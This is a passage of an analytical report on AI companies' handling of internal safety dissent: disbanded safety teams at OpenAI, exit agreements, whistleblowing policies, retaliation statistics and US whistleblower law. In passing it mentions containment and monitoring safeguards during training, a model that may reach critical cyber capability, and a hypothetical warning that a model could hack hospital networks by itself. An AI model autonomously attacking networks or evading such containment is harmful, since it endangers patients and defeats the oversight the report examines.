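In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage called his job at OpenAI "essentially my dream job". He left because he wanted fewer constraints. Fortune reported that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research. He also wanted to work on problems that affect the whole industry, and had already told the executives and the board much of what he thought OpenAI needed to do. He wrote that no leading AI company was ready for AGI, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

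If he was right about that, they had little reason to punish him for saying it. Obsolete points out that Brundage had also been among the first employees to call for Altman's return in November 2023. He had a real complaint about the limits on his research, but his account does not describe them as a penalty for anything he had said.

Obsolete suggests that his friendly tone may not reflect his full views, because someone who thinks OpenAI can still improve might avoid harsh criticism for fear of driving away the safety-minded people it needs. That is plausible, but the same could be true of almost any polite resignation, so it isn't evidence of a hidden grievance.

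Cost-cutting doesn't explain the dissolution of the AGI readiness team well, because OpenAI had just raised $6.6 billion and had added nearly 1,000 employees in about a year. Integration into other teams would explain what happened to part of the team's work. Its economists moved under Ronnie Chatterji, the chief economist, and other members joined other teams, according to Quartz. But no public announcement named a successor to Brundage as adviser on AGI readiness, and advising a board doesn't fit naturally into a product team's work. A policy researcher who had worked closely with Brundage left soon afterwards, telling colleagues that after the team's dissolution she could pursue OpenAI's mission better from outside.

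Having a named owner did not settle the complaint about publishing, which Tom Cunningham raised again when he left the economists' team in 2025.

### Mission Alignment

According to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*, OpenAI's Mission Alignment team mainly explained the company's mission to employees and the public, and also helped check that internal operations were consistent with it. Its closure was therefore a smaller loss to testing than its name suggests, since "alignment" usually means technical research on making AI systems behave as intended.

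Different versions of TechCrunch's article *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) describe the team's work differently. In one opening, the team worked to make AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values", while in another, quoted by Ftrain, it communicated the company's mission.

Altman announced OpenAI's mission alignment team in September 2024, with Joshua Achiam as its leader. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI transferred the team's seven members in early 2026 and made Achiam "chief futurist". The company called this a routine reorganisation, and Achiam said the team's research was "wrapping up", according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*.

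None of these reports describes an objection by Achiam or his team, so there is no known objection for OpenAI to have punished. Moving seven people to other jobs would also save little money. Integration is the most natural explanation for moving the communication work. It is a weaker explanation for moving the work of checking whether the company lives up to its own mission, because that requires some distance from the people whose decisions are under review. Achiam had left OpenAI by August.

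### Preparedness and the merger of safety with research

OpenAI made a larger change in July 2026, when it merged its safety and research organisations. Its safety teams began reporting to Mia Glaese, whose role expanded to cover both safety and research, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) places the merger in a long series of departures by safety staff and disbanded teams.

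Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote in a staff memo obtained by WIRED that the reason was that safety work had become harder to coordinate as OpenAI trained models faster and released them after shorter cycles. He also said publicly that safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Both statements support the integration explanation. But it is unclear from the reporting on the memo whether OpenAI would delay a release for tests or fit the tests to the release schedule when the two conflict.

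The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assesses whether models could cause catastrophic harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said it had research leaders for each kind of risk, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for its earlier version of the story and said the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team.

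OpenAI does not dispute that separate senior staff now handle biological and cyber risks, as The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out. The two accounts differ mainly over whether those staff still form a team.

There is again little evidence that OpenAI was punishing anyone. Scandinaro stayed at the company to work on AI that improves itself, and nobody appears to have lost a job. OpenAI reportedly described the change as "streamlining" before it sold shares to the public, and Altman had asked staff to drop "side quests". These remarks suggest cost-cutting, although a reorganisation without layoffs saves little money.

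According to The Next Web, OpenAI might gain because specialists who sit beside the engineers may catch problems sooner, whereas warnings to a central team can be filed and forgotten. But it might lose a team that outsiders could hold responsible for declaring that a model had become too dangerous. OpenAI had not said who made that kind of decision when it slowed work on Astra in August.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities in the company's Preparedness Framework, which sets its danger levels. So the loss of a separate head had not stopped OpenAI from identifying a serious risk and acting on it.

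Frequent changes of leader may have weakened Preparedness more than its place in the organisation did. OpenAI removed Aleksander Madry from the leadership in July 2024. Another leader stepped down in April 2025, when the company consolidated oversight under an internal Safety Advisory Group, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. Scandinaro arrived from Anthropic in February 2026 and held the post for about five months. None of the three had very long to earn the trust a new leader needs to win an argument about delaying a release.

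### Where safety work has grown

A list of closed teams leaves out new teams and safety work that has expanded elsewhere. Infobae reported that after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI moved 25% of its production engineers from products to working only on safety, in what Altman called the company's first "safety sprint". That could be far more people than Superalignment ever had, depending on how many production engineers OpenAI has. OpenAI also said in August that it was strengthening its monitoring, alignment and containment safeguards throughout training.

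This is good evidence against the claim that OpenAI has simply been cutting safety work. But a sprint is temporary, and product engineers who secure a test environment do a different job from a team that studies how to control future models or advises the board. OpenAI could well have more people working on safety than in 2023 but fewer whose job is to tell its leaders when they are wrong.

### Records that would tell the explanations apart

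The simplest place to start would be staff lists showing what each member of a closed safety team, outspoken or not, was doing six months after it closed. The same lists for teams outside safety would show whether everyone was facing cuts.

Computing budgets would show whether the safety research kept its resources. For Superalignment, the useful records are the quarterly allocations from July 2023 onwards and every request for extra GPU time, with the response. A comparison would also require other teams' requests and any later allocations to the same research.

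The power to delay a release is harder to measure, because a team with real authority may rarely have to use it. Suppose a safety team asked for more time on five releases before a merger and got it on three, and its former members asked once in the following year and were refused. They may have found fewer problems, or they may have given up asking. Comparing their test results with the release decisions would help show which is true. Outside assessors could do this if a company let them see both.

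## Exit agreements, confidentiality rules and whistleblowing policies

AI companies keep their staff lists, computing budgets and release decisions mostly private, but some of their contracts have leaked, and they have published some of their rules on raising concerns. Readers can use these documents without taking anyone's word for a manager's motive. The documents can prove that a company had the power under its contracts to silence people, or that it promised in its policies not to punish them, but not how it treated a particular employee.

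### OpenAI's exit agreements until May 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI gave departing employees a separation agreement to sign. Such agreements usually include a release, in which the employee gives up legal claims against the employer. OpenAI's also included a nondisclosure agreement, which protects company secrets, and a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise OpenAI. Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist who had seen the terms, revealed them on 17 May in a passage that Simon Willison, a programmer, reproduces on his blog.

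A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism even when it reveals nothing confidential. Jan Leike's public criticism of OpenAI's priorities that month is an example of such criticism.

OpenAI employees were under pressure to sign the exit agreement because anyone who declined, or who signed and later broke it, could lose all of their vested equity, which they had already earned. Business Insider explained that start-up employees often accept a lower salary in return for shares that could be worth millions if the company succeeds. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

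AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024) reports that OpenAI also wanted an answer fairly quickly, so people had little time to find a lawyer. Anyone who signed broke the agreement just by acknowledging that it existed, so they could not warn a colleague who was about to leave. The silence of people who left OpenAI before May 2024 is therefore very weak evidence that they were happy with its safety work.

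### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo, who later encouraged his former colleague Jacob Coxon to resign, left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would build artificial general intelligence responsibly. He refused to sign an exit agreement, which put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues. They write that OpenAI backed down in the face of media coverage.

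The day after Vox's first report, Sam Altman posted an apology, which Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reprints. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if they refused to sign. If that is right, Kokotajlo kept his shares. Altman also wrote about the provision, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

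Vox then published company documents that cast doubt on this last claim. One, signed by Altman and dated 10 April 2023, set up the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity and gave it sweeping power over employees' shares. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* took the documents to suggest that he knew. But chief executives sign a lot of incorporation papers, and he may not have read every clause. He approved the power by signing, but that doesn't prove he knew how staff were using it.

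OpenAI's threat to take employees' shares could pressure them to sign even though the company had never carried it out. An employee could not have known this, and would have risked a fortune by refusing.

The exit agreements are not evidence that OpenAI retaliated against anyone in particular, because it seems to have given them to departing employees generally, including people who had never raised a concern. Taking Kokotajlo's shares would have been an adverse action, but it would have punished him for refusing to promise silence rather than for a warning he had already given.

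### What the contracts allow now

In a survey for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI said that it currently uses no non-disparagement clauses, except where the company and an employee have agreed not to criticise each other. Its confidentiality clauses may still restrict what people say in public, but not what they tell regulators or report internally.

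The exception for mutual agreements may still keep some of the people with the most serious complaints quiet, because companies and employees often sign such agreements to settle disputes. The 2024 reversal also protected only vested equity. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that most OpenAI staff are at-will employees who could lose lucrative future payouts if the company dismissed them.

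Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024. Meta has enforced such a clause against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook who did not work on AI safety. It accused her of breaking the agreement she had signed when she left. An emergency arbitration ruling forbids her to promote her memoir, *Careless People*, or to disparage the company, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach, according to the Future of Life Institute.

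### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July 2024 it emerged that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, whose rules prohibit agreements that discourage people from reporting to it. According to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, their letter to the SEC's chair, dated 1 July, was sent on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers, so the public does not know how many there were.

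The whistleblowers made three main allegations about OpenAI's agreements, according to WhatJobs' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File SEC Complaint Over Safety Risks*. They said employees had to give up their right to the money the federal government pays some whistleblowers, and needed the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. They also said the agreements made no exception for reporting breaches of securities law. The whistleblowers urged the SEC to investigate the old agreements immediately and to review what OpenAI was doing to fix them, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024).

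These allegations are much easier to check than a claim of retaliation because they are mostly about the wording of contracts, which the SEC could read without working out why anyone had lost a job. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, shared these concerns and wrote to Altman on 1 August that the agreements "may be stifling your employees from making protected disclosures to government regulators" (Grassley, 2024).

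The Information mentioned the complaint again in 2026, when it reported on OpenAI's new whistleblowing policy. It reported no SEC finding, only that OpenAI had since dropped the rule tying equity to silence. The SEC usually keeps its investigations confidential, so the lack of an announcement does not mean that it rejected the complaint. Until the SEC rules, the claim that the agreements were illegal is an allegation, but Altman admitted that the threat to vested equity was in the documents.

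### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees, one had left Google DeepMind, and one worked there after a period at Anthropic, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI, DeepMind insiders demand AI whistleblower protections*. The letter asked AI companies to commit to four principles, which Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* summarises roughly as follows:

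1. Companies will not retaliate against employees who voice safety concerns.
2. They will support an anonymous way to report risks.
3. They will allow a culture of open criticism.
4. They will not use non-disparagement or nondisclosure agreements to stop employees speaking out about risks.

Under the second principle, the signatories wanted reports to go to the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They also wanted anonymity to be verifiable, because employees who fear their managers have little reason to trust a hotline those managers run.

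The signatories considered ordinary whistleblower laws insufficient because many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Some said they feared retaliation, "given the history of such cases across the industry". OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", but its reply did not commit it to any of the four principles.

### OpenAI's policy on raising concerns

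OpenAI published a whistleblowing policy in October 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the new version the most comprehensive among leading AI companies. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports AI industry whistleblowers, published that assessment after sending OpenAI detailed criticism of the old version, so it was partly judging changes it had asked for.

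The expanded policy (OpenAI, 2026) forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith. It defines retaliation broadly, to include dismissal, demotion, reduced responsibilities and "a pattern of intentionally isolating you". The definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management", so a manager who resents an employee could try to present a bad review as honest feedback.

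OpenAI handles misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. If a tester reports that she believes a colleague falsified a result, OpenAI treats this as misconduct. It aims to acknowledge her report within two business days, assigns an investigator and normally updates her within 30 days. If she instead believes that the tests were honest but too short, her report would be an AI safety concern, a category that includes gaps in testing and launch processes. The Compliance team would ask experts whether the right people had made the decision with enough information, and could then refer the concern to senior leadership or a board committee. OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation, and it sets no deadline for finishing.

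A request for more testing will therefore usually get the weaker process. This is reasonable, because people can fairly disagree about how long to test a model without anyone necessarily having done anything wrong. The ban on retaliation applies in both cases. But if managers consider an employee's request and refuse it, she may get nothing from the policy except confirmation that they were entitled to refuse.

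Staff may also report to outside authorities, such as regulators, the police or Congress, without telling OpenAI first, but the policy does not list journalists among them. Under the policy, EU staff who go to the press may be protected where the law requires it, but only in limited circumstances, such as when the company or an authority has failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. An employee in Dublin who spoke to a newspaper might therefore be able to rely on the policy, while a colleague in San Francisco could not.

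The policy's examples of misconduct include "unauthorized creation/use of alternative communication channels", "improper system access" and unauthorised disclosure to third parties. These closely resemble what OpenAI later held against Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, whom it dismissed in October 2026. This helps OpenAI's case, because it wrote the rules nine months before the dismissals and so did not invent them to justify its decision.

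It does not show that OpenAI applied the rules fairly. The word "unauthorized" leaves unclear what managers had allowed. The policy protects reports to certain authorities, and an outside assessor is not one of them, so Korbak could not easily claim that protection for his messages to METR. He may not have needed it if his managers had approved the contact.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

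AIWI began campaigning in July 2025 for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. However, Anthropic publicly endorsed SB 53, a California law with such protections, in September 2025.

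Anthropic published part of its rules that December. They cover suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework it uses to manage severe risks from its models. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that reports go to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, or to its president if they concern that officer. Anthropic deals with other misconduct under unpublished policies. The published rules do not obviously cover an employee who thinks the framework itself requires too little testing, because she is not reporting a breach of it.

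Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own, though Google's code of conduct describes ways to raise concerns and forbids retaliation. In an interview with Fortune (2025), Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute praised Google's transparency about its whistleblower policy. But Google gave many of the details in answers to the institute's survey rather than by publishing the policy.

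Meta has an internal whistleblower policy and summarises it in its code of conduct. It is also working on a procedure for catastrophic AI risks, under which reports would reach its governance staff, its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk. These people should understand a technical warning, but some of them may have made the decision the employee is questioning.

xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had a policy but kept it private. It has said publicly that employees may tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. That is a narrow promise, since a safety researcher would ideally raise the alarm well before a threat is imminent.

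The table compares the five companies using OpenAI's policy, the institute's 2026 index and AIWI's reviews.

| Company | Is the text public? | Who may report | To whom | Reports to outside bodies | Ban on retaliation | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Staff, contractors and others working for it; former staff where EU law requires | Managers, Compliance, HR, Legal or an anonymous line | Yes, to authorities | Yes | No |
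| Anthropic | Partly | Employees and board members; apparently research partners | Responsible Scaling Officer, president or an anonymous service | Yes | Yes | No, but it promises internal and external reviews |
| Google DeepMind | No; Google's code of conduct only | Employees and the extended workforce | Channels named in the code | Yes, by its own account | Yes | No |
| Meta | No; summary only | Meta personnel | Several channels, including an outside service | Yes, with less detail | Yes | No |
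| xAI | No | Unclear | Several channels, by its own account | Government agencies, for imminent threats | Yes, by its own account | No |

### How reliable the grades are

The Future of Life Institute scored each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points, drawn largely from international standards and EU law. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. The institute gave no points where it had no information, so xAI's low score partly reflects its secrecy. Its actual policy could be better, but people considering a job there cannot find out.

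The small differences between the top three mean very little. The index gives OpenAI zero for letting investigators exchange messages with people who report anonymously, which looks like a mistake because the January policy describes such a system. Full marks on that point would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6, level with Google.

Google's score has a different weakness, because it rests on the company's own survey answers, which can overstate the protection a policy gives. OpenAI, for example, told the institute that it fully protects disclosures to external parties, which in the survey question included journalists and civil-society groups. But it added that its policy specifically protects reports to government agencies, which is a much narrower promise. OpenAI's policy is public, so anyone can see the difference, but nobody outside Google can check Google's answers in the same way.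 AIWI's *AI Companies* cites a separate evaluation of over 70 companies in the Netherlands that ranked Google's whistleblowing system among the bottom three.

Meta scored full marks for listing the kinds of retaliation it forbids, but zero on whether its policy states that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot block safety reports. The institute concluded that Meta undermined its policy by enforcing its agreement with Wynn-Williams.

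### Publishing what happens to reports

None of the five companies publishes figures that would show whether its policy works. Microsoft, which neither the institute nor AIWI grades, does publish yearly whistleblowing statistics, according to the index. AIWI cites a 2024 study in which 54% of 70 Dutch companies published such statistics.

AIWI wants AI companies to report how many concerns they receive, how they resolve them, how many people complain of retaliation, and what share of those who raised a concern have since left. The last figure would be particularly useful. If, for example, a quarter of the researchers who used OpenAI's Integrity Line left within a year, compared with a tenth of colleagues in similar jobs, the company would need to explain the difference. The difference would not prove retaliation, because unhappy people are more likely both to complain and to resign, but reporting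 dismissals and resignations separately would make it easier to interpret.

The number of reports is harder to interpret. Researchers at George Washington University studied nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 US companies and found that companies with more reports tended to face fewer government fines and serious lawsuits. Employees may report more where they trust the system, so an AI company that announced only two concerns in a year could have few problems, or its employees could be afraid to use the hotline.

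## How often concerns lead to reprisal: surveys and counts

The leading AI companies don't publish how many people raised concerns or how many of them faced retaliation, so outsiders can't directly calculate how risky it is to raise one. They have to rely on a few weak surveys of AI staff and some better studies of other industries, which report retaliation rates from under 1% to 82%. The rates differ so much mainly because the researchers counted different people and accepted different kinds of proof.

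### Surveys of AI staff

No published survey gives a reliable rate of retaliation at AI companies. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a poll by Movchan Agency, a marketing agency, in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% said they feared blacklisting in the industry and 40% said they feared losing equity.

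The poll measured fear rather than retaliation, since employers can't retaliate over concerns that workers never raised. The question also covered any "safety, capability, or accuracy" concern, so an engineer who let an exaggerated sales claim pass would count the same as a tester who kept quiet about a dangerous model. "AI workers" could mean staff at OpenAI or at a small firm that sells chatbots, and the percentages alone don't show how many people answered or how the agency found them. The percentages therefore can't be used as an estimate for the companies that build the most advanced models.

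AIWI, the whistleblower support group, has designed a more careful survey with Coventry University. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what concerns people are aware of, what stops them from speaking up, how concerns are evaluated and which channels exist for raising them. To exclude outsiders, AIWI recruits through particular routes, asks trivial questions that only insiders could answer, and removes contradictory responses. It has promised a report but does not appear to have published any results.

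The survey protects its respondents well, but this makes the answers harder to interpret. Participation is voluntary, and people with a grievance have more reason to take part. Respondents can skip any question, including which company they work for. AIWI doesn't track IP addresses, so it may struggle to tell whether someone has answered twice. The survey mostly covers barriers to raising concerns and the channels for doing so, so the results may not include a rate of retaliation.

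A random sample would require a staff list, which companies have little reason to provide. According to Transformer, one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter after AIWI asked the company's employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels.

Interviews give a better idea of what employees fear, but they can't show how common reprisals are. In AIWI's *Call on AI Companies*, one insider expected that using the official channels would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". If that is typical, a count of dismissals would miss most retaliation. In the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI*, Alessia Vlasceanu, who led an interview study of AI engineers, described organisations "where raising concerns costs you professionally".

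After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, six people told Huamani that some AI workers were urging top executives to pause development. Employees discussed his posts in office messaging channels, in encrypted chats and at private dinners. Some may talk freely with each other but be careful about what their managers hear.

### Employees who exposed fraud

The highest figure, 82%, comes from Dyck, Morse and Zingales's *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009). They started with shareholder lawsuits against large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They removed weak cases, including those that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million, which left 216 alleged frauds. They then read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed the fraud.

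In 27 of the cases Dyck and colleagues studied, the whistleblower was an employee. The whistleblower stayed anonymous in 37% of these. In 82% of the rest, which works out at 14 out of 17, the whistleblower lost their job, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly altered. Elsewhere in the paper, Dyck and colleagues describe these outcomes as what the whistleblowers alleged.

The 82% is only a rough measure of retaliation. Their list of cases includes a HealthSouth vice-president whose 27-month sentence would have damaged his career whatever his employer did. It also includes the chief executive of ICG, who left within a month of forcing the company to reveal its problems but was running another company within a year. But it counts the finance chief of JDN Realty among the three who escaped retaliation, even though he received $2.3 million after suing for wrongful dismissal.

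Of the named whistleblowers, 29% sued for wrongful dismissal. Dyck and colleagues also could not tell whether companies had dismissed these people for raising the fraud internally or whether some had exposed it in revenge for being dismissed.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found a somewhat lower rate. The study used 30 cases picked at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a group that works with whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and came from 15 industries. Between 17 and 20 of the whistleblowers (57% to 67%) suffered retaliation, a range that allows for cases with missing information.

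Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample favours famous cases and leaves out people whose reports achieved nothing and people who never reported. Half of the whistleblowers in the sample made their first report outside their organisation.

Most of the people in these two studies had exposed serious wrongdoing, and the exposure often did the organisation great harm. An AI researcher who asks her manager for two more weeks of testing is much less of a threat, so neither study can be used to predict what will happen to her.

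### Employees who reported any misconduct

Workplace surveys include far more ordinary complaints. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI) has surveyed US workers since 1994 and now runs a global survey. One edition covered more than 75,000 employees in 42 countries, according to VCU's *Compliance Corner*. Jaeger writes that in both the 2020 and 2023 reports, 46% of those who reported misconduct said they experienced retaliation.

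ECI (2021) calls this the retaliation "perceived by employees", and nobody checks whether those perceptions are correct. The survey can therefore overcount or undercount retaliation. Someone who misses a promotion after complaining may blame the complaint when a colleague was better qualified, while others may never learn that they were passed over because they complained.

The US figures also changed a lot within a few years. In 2011, 22% of US workers who had reported wrongdoing said they faced retaliation, according to the CFA Institute. ECI's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018) put the rate at 44%, up from 22% in 2013, and reported that retaliation had doubled. Some of the increase could come from a change in method, because ECI revised and combined its US and global surveys in 2017, though employers may also have become harsher.

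Reported rates of retaliation also depend on who is asked. In EY's *Global Integrity Report*, 16% of employees and four in ten board members said they had faced retaliation or seen someone else suffer for reporting misconduct. Directors probably hear about more cases than a typical employee does, so their higher figure doesn't mean that companies punish directors more often.

### Complaints to the US Labor Department

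The lowest rate comes from OSHA, which is part of the Labor Department. It recorded 3,649 determinations on retaliation complaints in the 2023 fiscal year:

| Outcome | Complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Finding of merit | 23 | 0.6% |
| Settled, including through another authority | 868 | 24% |
| Dismissed | 2,154 | 59% |
| Withdrawn | 562 | 15% |
| Taken to court before OSHA finished | 42 | 1% |

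About three-quarters of these complaints fell under the general workplace safety law, and none of the categories is for AI. The category closest to the fraud study is complaints under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report corporate fraud. OSHA made 114 determinations under that law that year, including two findings of merit and 17 settlements.

So fewer than 2% of these fraud complaints led to a finding of retaliation, while Dyck and colleagues found that 82% of named fraud whistleblowers had suffered for speaking up. The figures differ partly because OSHA applies a legal standard of proof and some employers settle first. Employers may settle because they expect to lose or because it is cheaper than a long dispute, so the 24% can't just be added to the 0.6%.

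A dismissed complaint may have received little scrutiny. The National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers' rights, found that OSHA closed half of the retaliation complaints workers filed during the pandemic without investigating them. If OSHA finds merit in few complaints, that is partly because it has limited staff and legal power to pursue them.

### Why the rates differ

| Study | People or cases counted | Evidence of retaliation | Rate |
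|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck and colleagues | Named employees who exposed large frauds | News reports of lost jobs or changed duties | 82% |
| Beri and Baker | Notable whistleblowers | Published accounts | 57–67% |
| ECI | Employees who reported any misconduct | The employee's own belief | 46% |
| EY | Employees in general | Having suffered or seen it | 16% |
| OSHA, 2023 | Complaints with an outcome | A finding of merit | 0.6% |

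A single workforce could produce rates as far apart as these. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people raise concerns in a year and their employers punish 100 of them, so the true rate is 10%.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who raise concerns, 100 are punished. If newspapers cover 20 of those 100 and five of the other 900, a researcher who relies on news reports would find 25 cases and a retaliation rate of 80%. A survey of all 1,000 would count the 100 and perhaps another 200 who wrongly blame an ordinary setback on their complaint, for a rate of 30%. If 100 people complain to an agency and it upholds two of the complaints, the agency's rate is 2%.

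News coverage of AI companies has the same bias towards dramatic cases. Timnit Gebru and Leopold Aschenbrenner are well known largely because they lost their jobs. A researcher who asks for another fortnight of tests and gets it rarely makes the news. Nobody knows how often such requests are granted, so the share of famous cases that ended in dismissal is a very poor guide to the risk for a typical employee.

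A second bias works in the opposite direction, because counts of retaliation leave out people who stay silent. Some were punished and then signed an agreement not to talk about it, and others never raised their concern.

The 2011 US survey gives a sense of how large this second group could be. Of every 100 workers, 45 had observed wrongdoing. About 29 of them reported it, and six of those said they met retaliation. The other 16 did not report it, and seven of those said they stayed silent because they feared retaliation.

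Fear can also make a workplace look safer than it is, because a company where everyone is too frightened to object has no retaliation to record. Dyck and colleagues make a related point about the whistleblowers they studied, who presumably spoke up because they expected to gain more than they would lose. Those who stayed silent may have had more to lose. But people can also overestimate the risk, particularly after a widely reported dismissal, so not everyone who kept quiet would necessarily have been punished.

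### The petition signatories at OpenAI

A petition avoids some of these problems because it identifies people who voiced a concern before anyone knows what will happen to them. According to the letter by Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition of July 2026. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed the letter's three writers on about 1 October, two days after the White House accord.

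How surprising three dismissals would be depends on OpenAI's usual dismissal rate, which is not public. If OpenAI dismisses 2% of its staff each year for any reason, the expected number among the signatories in the 65 days to 1 October would be 394 × 0.02 × 65/365, or about 1.4. If it dismisses 0.5% a year, the expected number would be about 0.35. Both rates are illustrative guesses.

It isn't clear that all three signed. In a post quoted by thezvi, Jasmine Wang wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed, but there is no similar public confirmation for Tomek Korbak or Mikita Balesni. The table gives the chance of at least one, two or three dismissals among the signatories, assuming each dismissal is independent of the others.

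| Dismissed signatories | If OpenAI dismisses 2% a year | If it dismisses 0.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 75% | 30% |
| At least 2 | 41% | 5% |
| At least 3 | 17% | 0.6% |

If only Wang signed, her dismissal would not be surprising at either rate. Three such dismissals would not be surprising at the higher rate but would be rare at the lower one.

But all three dismissals came out of one investigation, so treating them as independent makes the result look much rarer than it was. To take an extreme case, if OpenAI only ever dismissed signatories in groups of three, the 0.6% would rise to about 11%. The choice of dates also exaggerates the coincidence, because the 65 days end on the day of the dismissals, and almost any group's dismissal rate looks high if the count stops just after a dismissal.

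A better test would compare the signatories with colleagues who did not sign. Suppose there were 4,000 such colleagues and OpenAI dismissed about 30 of them over the same 65 days. The signatories would then have fared no worse than their colleagues. If OpenAI dismissed only two, the signatories would have fared much worse, although OpenAI might still have had a good reason for each dismissal.

Signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is also a fairly safe way to object. Korbak and Balesni had done something more unusual by pressing for outside access and for limits on unreadable reasoning. If 25 people at OpenAI worked on those issues, dismissing two of them in about two months would be a rate of 8%, far higher than among the signatories. However, those 25 would also have had the most contact with outside organisations, and so the most opportunities to break the rules on sensitive information.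 A high dismissal rate among them would therefore be consistent with either OpenAI's explanation or the researchers'.

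## What the law protects and what a claimant must prove

Some of the retaliation in those surveys was probably legal. US whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that someone has broken the law, and no US law sets a minimum time for testing an AI model. An employee who warns that a model is dangerous but can't name a rule the company has broken may have no claim, even if the company admits it dismissed her for the warning.

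The US has no general whistleblower law for private companies, and most states protect only reports of legal violations, as Sayidali and colleagues explain. The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect staff at a publicly traded AI company who report fraud against shareholders or a breach of the Securities and Exchange Commission's rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. A tester might be able to rely on the Act if she reported that her employer had told investors about safety tests it had skipped, but not if she reported only that she thought the tests were too short.

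### An invented tester

Suppose Helen tests AI models' hacking ability at a large company in San Francisco. The company has planned four weeks of tests for a new model but cuts them to one. On 1 June she warns that the model may be able to break into hospital networks by itself, and that one week is too short to find out. The company dismisses her 49 days later, on 20 July, for what it calls poor teamwork.

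Whether Helen has a claim depends on where she works, what exactly she reported and whom she told.

### What "substantial and specific danger" means

Some laws protect a warning about a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act uses this standard but covers only government employees. According to Sayidali and colleagues, courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak up. In a 2008 case about a police chief who had warned of understaffing, a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be.

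A warning is specific only if it identifies what might go wrong and how. Jacob Coxon's claim that AI companies are gambling with people's lives would probably be too general. Helen's warning is much closer to being specific enough, because she names a model, an ability and a likely victim.

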